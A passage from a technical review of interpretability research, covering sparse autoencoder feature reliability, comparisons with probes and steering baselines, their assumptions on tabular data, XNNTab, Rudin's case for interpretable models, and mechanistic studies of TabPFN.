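Chanin and colleagues then traced the "short" example in Gemma-2-2B. The "short" feature pointed only slightly along the direction a probe had found for "starts with S". But it was about five times as active as the general "starts with S" feature usually was, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction, ablating it made little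 difference. The model still represented the first letter, but through the "short" feature instead of the one labelled "starts with S".

They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates how common it is, because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes over.

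Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic, so that no unit splits into smaller ones. To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger GPT-2 dictionary into a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated information already there. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768.

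To test whether features are atomic, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It described each direction as a combination of about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The "Einstein" feature was made up of directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The basic directions also resembled the features of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2, so the larger dictionary's features were partly combinations of concepts that the smaller one stored separately.

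This is good evidence that dictionary size affects which units researchers find, but weaker evidence about which units GPT-2 uses. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and a model could have learned to use "Einstein" as a single unit even though its direction overlaps with the one for "scientist". Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

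### Untrained networks and networks with known units

A label can describe a feature accurately even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and scored the features' labels automatically. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average scores were similar to those for trained transformers in several settings. One reason may be that an untrained transformer still gives every token its own starting vector. A feature can therefore respond to one particular word, and a label naming that word can score highly.

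Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, but features could still receive high label scores. Seed stability therefore distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one better than label scores do. Anyone who reports well-labelled features in a new kind of model should run the same procedure on an untrained copy.

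The opposite test uses a network whose units are known. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active on any token. The MLP's output is then a sum of eight neurons' directions, which is the form a sparse autoencoder assumes. The neurons were easier to label than those of an ordinary model with the same prediction error. Given a neuron's label, a language model recognised 87% of examples correctly, compared with 61% for neurons in the ordinary model.

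They then gave a sparse autoencoder the right dictionary size and number of active features. On average, a neuron's true direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.465 with the closest feature. This is above the roughly 0.24 expected for the best match among 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space, but far below the 0.7 that researchers usually require to call two features the same. The autoencoder matched the neurons this poorly even though its normalised reconstruction error was just 0.038. A transcoder, which learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, reached a similarity of 0.709. The ranking was the same for the other sparsity levels and versions they tried.

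This is the most direct evidence in the dispute, because Korznikov and colleagues could compare the features with the model's actual units. It comes from one layer of a very small model with an unusual design. But the autoencoder failed even though the conditions favoured it, which suggests that looking only at a layer's output discards information needed to identify the units.

### Probing and steering against simpler methods

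If features are the model's units, they should be good at detecting concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built on features with ordinary probes on the dense representation across 113 classification tasks. These included versions with few labels, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and changes in the data, where a good set of concepts might help. Feature probes did better on some tasks, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement.

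The choice of baseline explains some of the disagreement between studies. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that positive results for Gemma models came from comparing features with only the last token's activation. Kantamneni and colleagues first found an advantage for features pooled over a whole text, but it shrank when they let the ordinary probe use the whole text too.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure in March 2025. The team used probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes performed very well. Probes restricted to a few features generalised less well, and training new dictionaries on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but kept them as one tool among several.

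*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and steering towards them in two Gemma 2 models. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered best, followed by finetuning the model. The best detection methods included the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it.

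Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a newer benchmark in which researchers steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language. The difference in means scored 84.5 when computed on the dense representation and 42.3 when computed on features. The two methods worked at different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

These comparisons are evidence that the features are less useful as tools, but they are less direct evidence about what the model uses. A probe for harmful intent learns from labelled examples, while the sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. The model may also have no single unit for "harmful intent" as a researcher would define it, in which case even a dictionary of its true units would do badly. These points don't explain the result on unfamiliar prompts as easily, because a probe limited to the model's real units should be less likely to learn chance patterns in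 its training data.

Successful steering would not settle the question either. Makelov and colleagues described a case in which an edit changes the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. Suppose one direction in the activation, *u*, tracks a concept but has no effect on the output, while another, *v*, affects the output but is normally zero. The activation (*u*, *v*) is (1, 0) when the concept is present and (−1, 0) when it is absent. A researcher patches the component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) from the first case into the second. This adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 1), which activates *v* and changes the output. The diagonal tracks the concept and controls the output, but the model used neither *u* nor *v* to produce its original answer.

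### Whether a feature covers everything its label promises

Absorption is one reason a feature may miss cases of its own concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured such misses, whatever their cause, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write 10 similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that also activate it. The method needs no written label, so a poor label cannot lower a feature's score.

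They applied it to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well, but of 1,347 features with very good label scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges, who did not know where the passages came from, rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. The misses therefore seem to come from the features rather than from badly written passages.

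The failure rate of about 6% among well-labelled features is modest, but it probably leaves out many difficult cases. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rarely active or that stopped responding when they shortened the text, which removed 79% of the features in dictionaries of this size. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, in all seven versions of the method they tested. Larger dictionaries offer more specific concepts, but their features are less reliable detectors on average. This matters most in safety or medical uses, where someone may take an inactive feature to mean that a danger is absent.

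### The case for sparse autoencoders

In the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results mostly test the wrong use. Someone who already knows the concept can collect examples and train a probe, which will usually work better. A probe cannot help people who do not know what a model has learned, because they have nothing to label, but a sparse autoencoder's dictionary gives them a list of candidate concepts to read through. On this view, the failures at detecting harmful intent are compatible with the successes at finding unexpected patterns.

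The argument is convincing within limits, because a discovery does not depend on the dictionary once someone has made it. If a feature suggests that a model reacts to abbreviated country names, a researcher can collect new examples and test the idea without the feature. Instability then mainly causes researchers to miss concepts. A third of features appear in only one of nine runs, so a concept's absence from a single dictionary is weak evidence that the model does not represent it. But defending the features this way means giving up the claim that they are the model's units, since they can be a good source of hypotheses without describing the model faithfully.

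Other defenders want to improve the dictionaries. Song and colleagues, in another position paper, urge the field to prioritize features that are consistent across runs and to report consistency routinely. They measure consistency by pairing the features of two dictionaries and averaging the similarity of the pairs. With suitable design choices, TopK dictionaries for a language model scored 0.80 on this measure. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed duplicates, built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often and trained it briefly. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and explained nearly as much variance, but the method requires training several dictionaries first.

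Consistency across training runs is necessary if the goal is a unique set of units, but not sufficient. Absorption lowers the training loss, so training favors leaving "short" out of the "starts with S" feature in every run. Dictionaries from different runs could therefore match perfectly and all contain the same error.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue that a dictionary trained on broad, general text uses its limited number of features on common patterns. They therefore trained theirs only on medical text, about 195,000 clinical questions and answers (50 million tokens). Their dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models explained about 15 to 20% more variance than general ones of the same size, and contained specific features, such as one for infectious mononucleosis.

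This is a practical way to address missing concepts, particularly in medical models. But it improves reconstruction, which was also good in the children's-story model where the features missed the true directions. With the same amount of data, fifty million tokens, Ghosh and colleagues found that only 29% of features matched their reference, though a narrow subject may need less data than general text.

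Features have a clear advantage over individual neurons. When Fereidouni and colleagues applied their separation score to 14 categories of encyclopedia article, neurons in Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.405 and features from a 65,000-entry dictionary averaged 0.680. They also tried to remove one concept from the model while leaving others intact. Their method reduces a unit's activity most when its value is typical of only the target concept. It worked better on features than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. Switching whole units off worked better on features in only 19 of 40, so the benefit depends on how one intervenes. The comparison also leaves out the directions found by probes, which are a stronger alternative to features than neurons are.

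### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies in October 2026 and argue that much of the disagreement comes from treating four questions as one. The questions are whether a dictionary recovers a known structure, whether its features have meaningful descriptions, whether it identifies computations the model performs, and whether it helps with a task. Success on one does not imply success on another. For example, a feature can be useful for steering even if the explanation of why it works is wrong.

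Different claims about features need different evidence. A description of a feature should predict its activity on unseen examples, including ones that resemble the concept but aren't instances of it. A claim that features help with detection needs a comparison with a well-tuned probe trained on the same labels. A claim about the model's own mechanism needs the most evidence: interventions that keep the reconstruction error in place, input changes that alter only the relevant meaning, and tests for other pathways that could produce the same result.

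Their practical advice is largely the same as that of Peng and colleagues. They recommend starting with a probe for a known concept and, for steering, a direction taken directly from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is worth the effort when researchers want a vocabulary they can reuse across many questions, or when it has shown a specific advantage.

Researchers match features across seeds by their directions or by the inputs that activate them, but matched features may not do the same thing in the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose intervening on matched features to see whether they have the same effect, with unmatched features of similar frequency as a control, but they have not yet run this experiment. If matched features had the same effect and the controls did not, seed stability would be evidence about how the model computes as well as how the autoencoder trains.

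## What the method assumes about data, tested on networks trained on one table

Almost all the tests of sparse autoencoders described so far used language models. The method may have worked there partly because text has properties that tables lack. The simplest way to check is to apply it to a network trained on a single table.

### What text provides and a table may not

Learning a dictionary is worthwhile only if the network represents more concepts than the layer has dimensions. Text mentions so many people, places and subjects that no layer could give each its own dimension. A table may have only twenty columns, fewer than the dimensions of a typical hidden layer. Combinations such as "over 70 with high troponin" could push the number of concepts above the number of dimensions, but training a network to predict one label doesn't reward it for keeping combinations that don't help. The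 last hidden layer needs to represent even less. In a network with two classes, each class's score is a weighted sum of that layer's numbers, and the prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. That difference is also a weighted sum, so only one direction in the layer affects the prediction.

The method also assumes that each concept is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues point out that most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. But every patient has an age, a blood pressure and a creatinine level. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did not overlap features that were always active. The condition applies to the concepts, not to the activation, whose numbers can all be nonzero, as Barez and colleagues note. Some tables do meet the condition. For example, a column for a rare diagnosis or a count of an unusual word in emails is zero in nearly every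 row.

Features are easiest to name when their content is either present or absent, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in a passage. Some concepts in text are graded, such as temperature, but in a medical table most columns are graded. A creatinine value of 1.4, for example, is a position on a scale with no clear point at which "creatinine" becomes present.

The method assumes that a direction means the same thing for every input. Elhage and colleagues call a representation decomposable if the meaning of each feature does not depend on the values of the others. Text comes close to meeting the assumption, because most words keep roughly the same meaning from one document to the next. A network trained on one table also has an advantage, because its columns never change. A tabular foundation model receives new columns with every table, so the meaning of its directions may change too.

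The method also assumes that a person can name a feature by looking at examples. This is easy with fifty passages about bridges but harder with fifty rows of twenty numbers, because every row has a value in every column and a reader can't easily see which values the rows share. Researchers therefore need a rule or a statistical summary, which can introduce errors of its own.

Finally, edits should produce activations similar to those that occur in normal use. A writer can mention a bridge in almost any passage, so moderately increasing a "bridge" feature produces an activation like that of some possible text. The columns of a table constrain one another much more. If a researcher turns on "severe kidney failure" and leaves "normal creatinine" on, the result matches no possible patient, and the researcher can learn little about real patients from the model's response. Bhalla and colleagues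 attribute the weak results of steering with single features to a similar problem. If each feature covers one stretch of a curve, changing one feature pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

### Twenty columns and sixteen entries

Suppose a table has 20 columns, all filled in for every patient, and a network stores each column along its own perpendicular direction. If a TopK autoencoder can use only 16 entries per patient, and each entry stands for one column, every reconstruction leaves out at least four columns. More training cannot fix this, because 16 entries cannot represent 20 independent numbers.

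Explained variance would barely reflect the loss. In a simple example, 20 columns are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, and the dictionary has two entries per column, one for values above the mean and one for values below it. The autoencoder keeps the 16 columns furthest from their means and reconstructs the other four as exactly average. Those four account for only about 0.14 of the total variance of 20, so explained variance is 0.993. But an inactive troponin entry now means only that 16 other columns were further from average. The entry could be active for one patient and inactive for another with the same troponin, depending on their other results.

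Correlated columns create another problem. Suppose two columns have a correlation of 0.8 and the autoencoder is allowed one active entry. If it always keeps whichever column is further from its mean, the average squared error is 0.62. If it uses a single direction halfway between the two, the error is 0.20. Training for reconstruction therefore favours a feature that mixes the columns.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, demonstrated this with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder that was allowed 11 active entries recovered the features exactly. When the limit was 5, the autoencoder learned only mixtures of the features, but its squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the correct dictionary under the same limit. In a smaller experiment, they started the autoencoder at the correct solution but allowed slightly too few active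 entries, and training moved it away from that solution.

Allowing twenty entries makes the reconstruction perfect in the twenty-column example, but does not identify the columns. Any other set of twenty perpendicular directions would rebuild the activations equally well, and training a TopK autoencoder does not favor the set that matches the columns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso choose the number of entries by finding where the dictionary's directions overlap least. This criterion cannot pick out the matching set here, because all these sets overlap equally.

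A real network may not store the table's columns this way. Its hidden layers could drop most of them and turn others into conditions that rarely hold, which would suit a sparse dictionary much better, so researchers have to measure how many features are active in the layer they study.

### Two ways to code creatinine

A dictionary can represent a graded value with a single entry whose strength follows the value, or with several entries that each cover a range. The table shows both representations for four creatinine levels. The single entry measures how far the level is above 0.6.

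| Creatinine | One graded entry | Below 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.5 | Above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | on | off | off |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | off | on | off |
| 1.4 | 0.8 | off | on | off |
| 2.3 | 1.7 | off | off | on |

The graded entry preserves the order of the patients and the distances between them, but it is active for everyone. A researcher who looks at the fifty patients with the strongest activity would probably call it "kidney failure", although most of the patients do not have kidney failure.

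The range entries are easier to label, and each is inactive for most patients. But they treat 1.1 and 1.4 as identical while separating 1.4 from 1.6. A patient with twenty filled columns also still needs twenty active entries, which exceeds the limit of 16.

The autoencoder's design restricts which concepts it can learn. If the network stores creatinine along one straight direction, each encoder value rises or falls steadily with creatinine before the ReLU. After the ReLU, an entry can be active above some level or below it, but never only between 1.0 and 1.5. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every type of sparse autoencoder assumes something about the shape of concepts. Types that rely on a straight cut to separate a concept from everything else work poorly when no such cut exists. The paper proposes an encoder based on distances, which could pick out a middle range.

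A TopK autoencoder can also isolate a middle range, because its entries compete to be active. A network may also bend a scale into a curve, which makes ranges easier to separate. The features that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B did not divide scales neatly. For calendar years, most of the dictionaries had some features that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. The year 1987 would then combine "ends in 7" and "the 1980s".

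### XNNTab, a network that predicts from its features

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, put these ideas to work on tables. Their model, XNNTab, has a sparse autoencoder built into it and makes its predictions from the autoencoder's features. They train it in four steps:

1. They train an ordinary network on the labelled rows. Its last hidden layer produces an activation *h*, and a decision layer with weights *W* turns *h* into a score for each class.
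2. They train a sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty and a tied encoder on *h*. It computes the features *f* = ReLU(*Mh* + *b*) and the reconstruction *ĥ* = *M*ᵀ*f*.
3. They freeze everything except the decision layer and retrain *W* to predict from *ĥ* instead of *h*.
4. They multiply the two remaining sets of weights, so that the class scores are *W*′*f*, with *W*′ = *WM*ᵀ.

In XNNTab, the rebuilt model, each score is a weighted sum of feature strengths. A feature with a strength of 2 and a weight of −0.3 for "high income" lowers that score by 0.6. The prediction is computed only from these features, so there is no reconstruction error to add back and no doubt that the features cause the prediction. But the original network could also use information the autoencoder discarded, so an explanation of XNNTab does not necessarily explain the original network.

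Elhadri and colleagues tested XNNTab on seven public tables, ranging in size from 1,000 rows (credit applicants) to 581,012 (patches of forest). They scored it by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right) and recall (the share of true cases of that class that it finds).

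| Table | XNNTab | Plain network | XGBoost | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.782 |
| Churn (bank customers) | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.601 |
| Credit | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.645 | 0.701 |
| Spambase (emails) | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.921 |
| Covertype (forest) | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.476 |
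| Gesture | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.224 |
| Car | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.358 |

Predicting from the features performs almost as well as using the plain network. XGBoost beats XNNTab on six of the seven tables, by 0.02 or less on five of them and by 0.064 on Covertype. Elhadri and colleagues describe even the Covertype gap as slight. XNNTab beats the single decision tree on every table and logistic regression on every table except Credit, but these are weak baselines, and the comparison leaves out the stronger interpretable models discussed below.

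The dictionary sizes are more informative than the scores. The last column gives the average number of active features per row, counting only activity above the cut-off that Elhadri and colleagues used for naming.

| Table | Numbers in the hidden layer | Features in the dictionary | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32 | 64 | 28.7 |
| Churn | 32 | 64 | 33 |
| Credit | 19 | 57 | 19 |
| Spambase | 5 | 10 | 3.3 |
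| Covertype | 175 | 175 | 115 |
| Gesture | 32 | 64 | 32 |
| Car | 44 | 88 | 27 |

An average row activates between 31% and 66% of the features in each dictionary, compared with less than 0.1% for Claude 3 Sonnet, so the features are not as rare as the method assumes. For Adult, Churn, Credit and Gesture, describing a row takes about as many features as the layer has numbers, so the dictionary's description is no shorter than the neurons'. Only Spambase rows have a short explanation, of about three features, probably more because the layer is narrow than because of the autoencoder. Elhadri and colleagues had chosen the network design with the smallest last hidden layer for each table.

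An obvious control would be to name the plain network's own neurons by the same procedure. They also feed directly into a decision layer, so they could be the terms in the same kind of weighted sum. If their rules were as good as those for the autoencoder's features, the autoencoder would add nothing.

### Whether the rules describe the features

Nobody could name these features by reading rows, so Elhadri and colleagues use the program Skope-rules. For each feature, they mark the training rows that activate it most strongly, and the program searches for short conditions that separate those rows from the rest. They accept only rules with no false positives in the training data and keep the one that covers the most marked rows. They try five cut-offs for strong activity and choose the one that produces rules for the most features.

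Each rule has about two or three conditions. One feature for the Adult dataset has the rule "not married, education level below 13 and capital gain of at most 8,028", which covers 11,625 of the 15,294 rows that strongly activate the feature, or 76%. Another has the rule "female, aged 18 or under and working at most 24 hours a week", which covers only 236 of the 978 rows that strongly activate it, or 24%.

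If a rule has no false positives, every row that fits it strongly activates the feature, but many other rows may do so too. In the second example, 742 of the 978 people who strongly activate the feature do not fit the rule. Using the rule to explain the model's prediction for one of them would describe that person incorrectly. On average, the rules cover 56% of the strongly activating rows across the 15 Adult features that Elhadri and colleagues list, and 40% across the five Spambase features.

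The rules also record only whether a feature is active, while the prediction depends on each feature's exact value, including values too weak to be used in naming the feature. XNNTab's F1 scores come from these exact values, so they are not evidence that the rules would predict as well. One could test this by setting each feature to a typical value when its rule applies and to zero otherwise, then measuring how many predictions change.

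Changing the cut-off does not solve the problem. An earlier paper on the design, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), reports that a higher cut-off for Adult gave rules with better coverage but left more features without any rule, and those features still contribute to the prediction. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that their naming is incomplete and that many active features make an explanation harder to follow. Because the sum is exact but the names of its terms are approximate, their description of XNNTab as "fully interpretable" is too strong.

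Seven of the 15 listed Adult features have rules that require capital gain, a graded column, to exceed a threshold. The thresholds range from 14,682 to 34,569, so someone with a gain of 40,000 meets that condition in all seven. One would expect overlapping thresholds from ReLU entries reading a value along a straight direction, although naming features from their strongest rows also favours such rules. The overlap increases the number of active features without adding a new concept each time. Elhadri and colleagues suggest pruning or combining the redundant features.

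### Rudin's case for models that need no explanation

A neural network may be the wrong starting point if the goal is a model of a table that people can understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth for structured data with meaningful columns. She writes that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on such data after proper preprocessing.

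Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. A program called CORELS found a list of three rules that is about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A defendant can check these rules by hand. With COMPAS, if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, most forms will contain at least one error, and neither the judge nor the defendant is likely to notice.

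Rudin also argues that an explanation of a black box "must be wrong" somewhere, because if it fully matched the model, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and nobody knows which. This criticism closely fits XNNTab's rules. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version of the proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

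Comparisons on fixed data may understate Rudin's case. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Her team gained much more by reading the models' results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them. A benchmark cannot measure this benefit, because everyone has to use the same table.

### How accurate the interpretable models are

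The strongest general-purpose candidates are additive models, which give each column its own curve and add up the results:

$$y = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

A basic additive model has one curve for each column, so a doctor could look up a patient's creatinine on its curve and read off exactly how much it adds to the predicted risk. A table with 57 columns would mean 57 curves, which is a lot to take in. The model also cannot represent interactions, such as a risk that rises only when age and troponin are both high. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small ones, but do worse where complicated interactions dominate.

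The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine from Microsoft Research, which learns the curves by boosting. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to that of XGBoost and random forests. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real tables. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting quantities.

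A broader test comes from a public benchmark that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, built from 51 tables, which they selected by hand from 1,053. It ranks methods by Elo rating, as in chess. If one method is rated *d* points above another, its expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a lead of 400 points means winning on about 91% of tables. A default random forest has a rating of 1,000. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the ratings as of October 2026. All the methods below except TabPFN-3.5 appear in their tuned and combined versions:

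| Method | Classification (38 tables) | Regression (13 tables) | All 51 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,845 | 2,144 | 1,859 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,416 | 1,515 | 1,411 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,365 | 1,444 | 1,359 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,302 | 1,150 | 1,254 |
| Linear model | 1,070 | 435 | 988 |

Explainable boosting machines nearly match XGBoost on classification, where XGBoost would win on about 59% of tables, but not on regression, where XGBoost would win on about 84%. TabPFN-3.5 would beat explainable boosting machines on about 97% of all tables.

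Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so *TabAbax* also gives each method's average gap to the best method on each table. The gap is 20.6% for the explainable boosting machine, 17.8% for XGBoost and 7.6% for TabPFN-3.5. On average, the explainable boosting machine, an additive model, is therefore slightly worse than XGBoost and considerably worse than TabPFN-3.5, a recent foundation model.

### When a black box is still worth explaining

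Rudin's argument holds only where an interpretable model predicts as well as a black box, and in 2026 interpretable models often predict worse on average. But on some of the 51 tables a simple model predicts as well as any other, and a hospital can check whether this is true of its own data by fitting an additive model. Researchers are also using the new methods to build interpretable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass.

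Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies best to a second model built to imitate the first. Mechanistic interpretability makes narrower claims about parts of the original model, and these can be true without covering everything it does. If ablating a feature shows that a network relies on the type of scanner used, that finding holds even if the rest of the network is not understood. Rudin cites a case of this kind, in which a network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" printed on the images. She says an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have exposed the problem.

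The two positions also agree when an explanation is complete. The formula that Nanda and colleagues extracted from the modular-addition network predicted better than the network, so anyone who needed the answers should have used the formula. Rudin accepts black boxes as a step towards such knowledge, as long as they are not the final product.

For networks trained on one table, her argument is still the stronger one. XNNTab is usually less accurate than boosted trees, and its rules describe its features less exactly than the curves of an additive model describe that model's columns. XNNTab would have to beat an explainable boosting machine on the same tables to justify its added complexity, and Elhadri and colleagues did not include that comparison. The case for explaining tabular foundation models is stronger because they are more accurate, which gives people a reason to use them.

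## Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model infers a new prediction rule for each table, so explaining a prediction requires explaining how the network's fixed weights and the table's labelled rows combine to produce it. Most of the research is on TabPFN and ranges from probes to attempts to identify the algorithm the model uses.

### How TabPFN processes a table

Hollmann and colleagues built TabPFN v2 around a grid with one vector per cell. For the four-patient table, in which the fourth patient's outcome is unknown, the model takes these steps:

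1. It rescales each column by the mean and standard deviation of the labelled rows, and a linear map turns each rescaled number into a vector.
2. It adds a random vector to all the cells of a column, with a different one for each column. Otherwise it could confuse two columns that contain the same values in a different order.
3. In each layer, attention first runs across the columns within each row. The fourth patient's troponin cell draws on her age, her blood pressure and the placeholder for her outcome.
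4. Attention then runs down the rows within each column. Her troponin cell draws on the other patients' troponin, and her placeholder draws on their known outcomes.
5. An MLP updates each cell's vector separately.
6. After the last layer, an output network converts the placeholder's vector into a score for each class, or into a distribution over possible values if the label is a quantity.

Unlabelled rows receive information only from labelled rows, so adding a fifth patient with an unknown outcome would not change the prediction for the fourth.

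The known outcomes can reach the fourth patient's placeholder directly in step 4. An outcome can also pass across a labelled row into that patient's troponin cell, down the column to the fourth patient's troponin cell, and, in the next layer, across her row to the placeholder. A vector in the troponin column may therefore contain information about who died after a single layer.

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* that, in practice, the default v2 model packs two columns into each vector, and its software supplies three differently transformed copies of the table. When they set the weights behind the random column vectors to zero, average accuracy on 49 tables did not change, apparently because packing columns together also helps the model tell them apart.

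### Intermediate results in the activations

Aviral Gupta and colleagues tested whether the quantities needed for a calculation can be read from TabPFN v2's activations. They made tables in which *z* = *ab* + *c*, had the model predict *z*, and trained linear probes on the activations for the test rows. The probe for the product *ab* improved sharply at layer 6 and got worse in the last layer. Another probe could read the answer from the placeholder's vector by layer 5. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to the intermediate vectors, gave the right answer only from around layer 8.

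They conclude that TabPFN follows the order of operations and multiplies before it adds, but the probes cannot show this. The product equals *z* − *c*, so a linear probe can get it by subtraction wherever *z* and *c* are both linearly readable. The product would still be readable if the model had found *z* another way, such as by interpolating between similar labelled rows. The timing doesn't support their conclusion either, because the answer was readable a layer before the product's score jumped. They also report no control with an untrained network.

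The same team probed TabPFN's activations for the coefficients α and β, using tables generated by *z* = α*x* + β*y*. In one experiment, every table had its own coefficients, and a probe that received a layer's activations for the whole table did badly even on its training examples. In a second experiment, they merged the tables into one and added a column that identified each pair of coefficients. A probe then recovered the coefficients well from a single row's activations, excluding the vector for the added column. They infer that TabPFN represents a coefficient differently for each table instead of using a universal code.

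This may be true, but the experiments differ in more than the number of tables. In the first, each table gave the probe only one example, and the probe's weights for each row applied to different random values in every table. In the second, every row was an example, and attention could copy the identifying value into the other cells. The probe could then learn which identifier goes with which coefficients, and the researchers suspect that it relied on signatures of this kind. A fairer comparison would give both probes the activations from one row at a time.

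Studies also disagree about how early the answer appears. Biloš and colleagues found that probes on TabPFN v2 had an average accuracy of 0.47 at layer 8 and 0.78 at layer 9, counting from 0. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) reports good predictions in the early layers of all six models studied, including TabPFN v2. The probes' training data may explain the difference. Biloš and colleagues trained their probes on labelled rows, whose vectors already contain the label, and tested them on unlabelled rows. Balef and colleagues avoided training their linear probes on labelled rows for this reason. The jump at layer 9 may therefore mark the point where the two kinds of row take on a common format, and the answer may be present in earlier layers.

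Later layers can still improve predictions after an early layer has produced an answer. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026, *When Does Depth Help?*) studied the 24 layers of TabPFN-3 that compare rows. They fitted a separate readout to each layer, and accuracy on 72 tables rose from 82.2% at layer 2 to 85.6% at layer 23. Across their full set of 272 tables, the predicted class had settled by layer 9 for 72.2% of rows. Rows that lay close to more than one class gained most from the later layers.

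### Neurons that track diagnoses

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for single neurons in TabPFN v2 that respond to one diagnosis. They used emergency-department records from the Boston hospital that supplied the data for MIMIC-IV, with 64 columns covering vital signs, complaints and medical history. The model predicted four yes-or-no outcomes at triage: death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of these, and admission to hospital. Its AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.88.

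Their two measures start from mutual information, which is how much a neuron's activity reduces uncertainty about whether a patient has a diagnosis. Let *q*ᵢⱼ be the share of all neurons that have at least as much mutual information with diagnosis *j* as neuron *i* does. Then

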